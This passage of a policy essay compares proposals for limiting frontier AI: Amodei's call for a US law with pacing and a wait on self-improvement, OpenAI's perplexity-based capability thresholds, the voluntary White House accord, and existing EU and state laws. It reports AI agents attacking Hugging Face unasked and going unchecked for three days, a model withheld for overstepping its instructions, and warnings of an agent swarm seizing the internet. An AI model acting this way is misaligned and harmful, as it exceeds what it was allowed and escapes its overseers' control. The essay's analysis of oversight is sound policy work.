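That is a fair reason to keep training methods secret, but a weaker one for being vague about the result. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public learned of that doubt only because METR had read the private version.

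The pace also affects what Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the study alongside the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. McCandlish promised on 5 November the company would publish its own assessment within weeks. If Anthropic agrees with Cotra, it will have to show that its safeguards are adequate for a model above the threshold. If they aren't, it will have to decide whether its lead is significant enough to oblige it to wait.

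## Who should set the limits: companies, agreements between them, or law

A company that sets its own limits can also lift them. On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for limits that would also bind their rivals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a law, while Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want the companies to agree on shared standards. The US government has so far preferred an accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, under which each company polices itself.

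### Amodei's case for a law

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The second was that agents had worked together on an attack on Hugging Face that nobody had asked for. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

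Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spend it on alignment. But he still rejects stopping altogether, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he expects great benefits from it.

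In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies sought government support for an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They were asking for the means to slow down, which is more modest than asking to slow down now. The AI Futures Project suggests it may be better to start with regulation in the United States.

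Amodei's second essay proposes five principles for a US law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details.

| Principle | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and report serious incidents |
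| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and regulators can block those that pose an unacceptable risk |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company must admit them, much as some banks admit supervisors |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors |
| Pacing | Regulators can block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match |

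Regulators could use their power to block training and internal use as well as releases. That would include internal tests like those behind the attack on Hugging Face, but regulators could act only if they learned of the warning signs, so they would depend heavily on the incident reports and the evaluators.

The waiting period is a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day rule. A qualified agency could extend it, and safety work would be exempt. If researchers lose a fifth of their work while they wait, as in the previous section's example, they would lose 12 to 18 days of research per new model over a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a model every two months, a 60-day wait would make each one available for research just as the next was ready.

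The rule's effect would depend heavily on what counts as "much more capable". A company could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. To prevent this, the agency would have to compare each new model with the last one that went through a waiting period.

Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also says, in a passage thezvi quotes with approval, that complying with it should not protect a company from liability. Under that rule, a family suing OpenAI over a death could win even if ChatGPT had passed every required test.

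### OpenAI's case for shared standards

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's proposal. It argues for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. OpenAI also wants developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what a model does.

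OpenAI's practical argument is that a careful company would not fall behind its competitors if every company had to meet the same standard, as with the common rule in the earlier worked example. OpenAI paused training in September, at what it calls a real cost, without knowing whether other companies were following comparable standards. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models in about a month that autumn.

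An agreement has this effect only if each company trusts the others to keep it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The proposal also gives governments no specific role. Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

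OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and that every frontier company should be willing to promise the same. Most would probably agree, because the promise doesn't specify how to tell when people have lost control.

### How perplexity works

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token, or unit of text, a probability. Suppose it gave the two tokens that actually came next probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/16, and the square root of that, 1/4, is the typical probability per token. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. For a text of N tokens,

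perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N),

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the measure on 22 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). His essay, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives log-perplexity, which is by convention the natural logarithm of perplexity. He measured it on OpenAI's code.

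| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit that none of them will cross until they can monitor models better, for example with a successor to reading the chain of thought. He worries partly because AI could start making rapid discoveries about pretraining, conceivably as soon as 2027, and he doubts that monitoring would improve as quickly.

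This kind of limit has an advantage over tests for dangerous abilities, because testers can look only for abilities they have thought of. A fall in perplexity gives some warning that unexpected abilities may appear.

Pachocki acknowledges four problems with the measure. Companies use different data for training and testing, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It doesn't reflect improvements made outside pretraining, such as chain-of-thought reasoning, which makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so scores have a floor, but nobody knows where it is. Near the floor, a small improvement in the score could mean a large gain in intelligence.

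The improvements that perplexity misses may matter most for safety. A company could train a model to be more persistent, or run a thousand copies of it together, without changing its perplexity score. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it overstepped its instructions, and hundreds of agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove accuracy.

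Companies now try to make the score as low as possible. Under a limit, a company near the threshold would prefer a higher one, and it could get it by testing its model on text unlike the training data. An outsider would therefore have to choose the text, keep it secret and run the test. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing commercially sensitive figures, but nobody outside the company can check results that come from its private code.

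Perplexity is also a poor measure of how far AI exceeds people, which OpenAI's first principle would limit. Redwood Research found in 2022 that even small language models beat people at predicting the next token, so by this measure AI overtook people before ChatGPT existed.

### Could people lose control of an aligned system?

OpenAI claims that humans may be unable to control AI that is vastly beyond their understanding, even if it is perfectly aligned. Suppose a finance minister uses an AI to draft the national budget. In the first year, her staff can check its reasoning. Ten years later, the budgets are much better, but nobody in the ministry can follow them, and whenever she has overruled the AI, the results have been worse. She can still reject a budget, but she no longer has good grounds to, so she has stopped making the decisions even though the AI has never disobeyed her.

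Business Today reports that Altman and Brockman strongly disagree with gradually handing control to AI. Altman said he didn't want to be a Labrador, apparently meaning a well-kept pet with little say in its own future.

People can often check what they couldn't have worked out themselves, so the argument's assumption that they can't doesn't always hold. Software can verify a mathematical proof that no person could have found, and people who don't understand the power grid can still tell whether the lights stay on. Checking is much harder when results take decades to appear or when people disagree about what counts as success, as they do about budgets.

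OpenAI also assumes that an aligned system would let people lose control. If people want to stay in charge, a system perfectly aligned with their wishes would presumably offer the minister several budgets, explain them in terms she understood and accept her choice even if she picked a worse one. OpenAI's assumption makes more sense if "aligned" means only that the AI does each task as its user intends, or if people would give up control for better results whatever the AI did. The second possibility seems quite likely, but the limit would then protect people from their own choices, which needs more justification than OpenAI gives.

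*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. The attack on Hugging Face could count against this view or for it, since nobody controlled the agents for three days, but OpenAI might have stopped them with better monitoring.

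### What the White House accord commits companies to

Amodei and Brockman had both signed the September accord, along with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company agreed to four layers of control:

- It monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they don't hack into other systems.
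- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it establishes no common auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor to assess whether its controls are operating "as intended", but the company also decides what is intended. In July, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every test in which a model used tools. If OpenAI had designed it that way, an auditor could truthfully have reported that the monitoring was working as intended while agents were breaking into Hugging Face.

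The board committee is a more useful idea, because a committee that hears directly from auditors would depend less on the chief executive being candid. OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and of Microsoft's test in India from an employee.

The accord does not limit capability, make companies wait or let outsiders stop a release. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Those terms fit Trump's response to Amodei's first essay. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump refused a slowdown,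 arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn these commitments into law over time. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. This may improve the chances of a bill, but Trump could veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

### What existing laws can stop

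The European Union has the clearest legal power over AI models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. California and New York rely on disclosure requirements and fines.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
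| Applies | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Main duties of the largest developers | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Similar to California's |
| Can it stop a release? | Yes, by restricting or withdrawing a model | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations |

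The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a fourth measure, Illinois's SB 315, as a transparency bill like those in California and New York. Anthropic backed all three bills, but by June 2026 Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough.

The EU does not require a licence before release, so a company can launch a model first and the Commission has to act afterwards. That could work for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers, but not for a model with published weights.

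California's law makes a company's safety promises enforceable, but the company writes those promises and can change them. thezvi says Anthropic has written a separate framework to comply with the law, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and worries that less willing companies could easily game any required risk report. The fines are also small. A $1m fine would equal about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, while a fine of 3% of annual revenue at that rate would be about $2bn.

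The US government halted Fable 5 with export controls because it had no law designed for restricting a model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that the country lacks a clear, public process for doing so, and that only Congress can create one that also binds the next administration. On 2 June, Trump had ordered agencies to build a framework for reviewing models before release, but companies could choose whether to take part.

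### Would limits protect the companies that ask for them?

The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that common limits may protect large firms from new competitors, because large firms can afford lawyers and have more influence over the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, makes the same complaint in Freedom Bunker. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

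That June, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that companies should develop it in the open if they want it to be safe. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so it gains from having more developers. Releasing a model openly lets outsiders find faults, but the developer cannot then fix copies that people have already downloaded, as with gpt-oss.

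Amodei answers the charge of protecting incumbents by proposing to exempt smaller companies. Anthropic's June framework, as The Decoder describes it, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500m a year from AI or spend over $1bn a year on AI research. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) also favours regulating large developers, partly because rules that define dangerous models by computing power soon go out of date. American law already regulates insurers and banks at the company level.

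A video start-up would fall far below Anthropic's thresholds, though a company about to catch up with OpenAI would not. But a common ceiling on capability would stop the leader first, while rivals below it could keep catching up. The ceiling would favour established companies mainly if they could prove sooner that their safeguards work, which is plausible because they have larger safety teams.

In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) worry that the industry will instead get a federal law that is too weak and overrides stronger state laws. They point to Washington state's facial recognition law, which Microsoft supported. It provided for optional audits, whereas many campaigners wanted a ban on police use. Amodei's proposal partly meets this objection because states could go further than the federal minimum, but companies could still lobby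 to keep that minimum low.

### When a safety pact becomes collusion

Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back better products. If three AI companies agreed not to release new models for six months, their customers would keep paying for older ones. The companies would save the cost of competing whether or not the delay made anyone safer.

A safety motive may not excuse an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, saying that low prices would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies would face a similar obstacle if they defended a joint pause by saying that the race between them was unsafe.

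Agreeing on how to measure perplexity carries much less antitrust risk for companies than agreeing on when to stop. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. By November lawyers were offering advice on the problem, including in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). If Congress imposed the limit, companies would not need to make a deal with their rivals, so the antitrust objection is stronger against OpenAI's proposal than against Amodei's.

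### Will China wait?

Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose a waiting period delays an American company's research by 12 to 18 days per model, as in the earlier example, and the company trains four such models a year. If Chinese companies didn't slow down at all, they would close a six-month gap in roughly two and a half to four years. The United States can therefore keep its lead for some time with a waiting period in place. An indefinite block on all models above a threshold could use up the lead much faster.

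Amodei also wants to preserve the lead with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote use of data centres. These measures make his proposed agreement with China harder to reach. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

Some Chinese companies are open to restraint. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its open model, and a DeepSeek researcher said the company was considering restrictions. The US and Chinese governments have also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised. A shared limit on capability would require far more trust, because each side would have to let the other check its most valuable models.

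### Is the danger exaggerated?

The Blaze points out that in 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company withheld the full version of GPT-2 over fears of fake news, impersonation and spam. The model now looks primitive, and the magazine says politicians should demand better evidence for the next warning. That is reasonable, and the evidence has improved. The fears about GPT-2 were predictions, whereas by 2026 AI agents had broken into companies. But Amodei concedes that the attack on Hugging Face did minimal economic damage, and the botnet he warns of is still only a prediction.

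Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures against superintelligence will make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They would rather reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. Risk assessments, incident reports and embedded evaluators would help reduce uncertainty, so people who disagree about the danger can still support much of Amodei's plan. The power to block training is harder to agree on, because it has drawbacks even if the danger isn't real.

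Others think Amodei asks for too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). With a ban, regulators wouldn't have to negotiate a new limit every few months, but someone would still have to decide which systems are too powerful for people to control, preferably before a company built one.

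The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that lawsuits can't set these limits. When a chemical plant explodes, insurance and compensation funds can pay the victims. No fund could compensate people for a catastrophe that affected all of humanity, so the law has to set limits beforehand. The article also cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

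### Who checks the regulator?

Le Pogam complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The government published no reasons for the order against Fable 5, which shows that this is a practical concern. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, accepts that the public now relies mostly on faith in the companies. But it opposes mandatory standards for now because it doubts that policymakers could design good ones.

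Courts can check a regulator if the law allows them to. American judges can normally overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary, so agencies have to give reasons. Congress largely exempted export controls from this kind of review. A new AI law with ordinary procedures would make officials more accountable than they were for the Fable 5 order. The law could also make a block expire after a fixed period unless the agency justified renewing it.

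Even an accountable regulator may be too cautious. People will blame officials who approve a model that later does harm, but they will rarely notice the software repair or medical discovery that a delay prevented. AI companies have the opposite bias, because they lose sales while they wait and pay for only part of the harm they cause. If the law required a regulator to publish its estimates of the harm a model might do and the benefits lost by delaying it, companies and their critics could at least challenge the figures.
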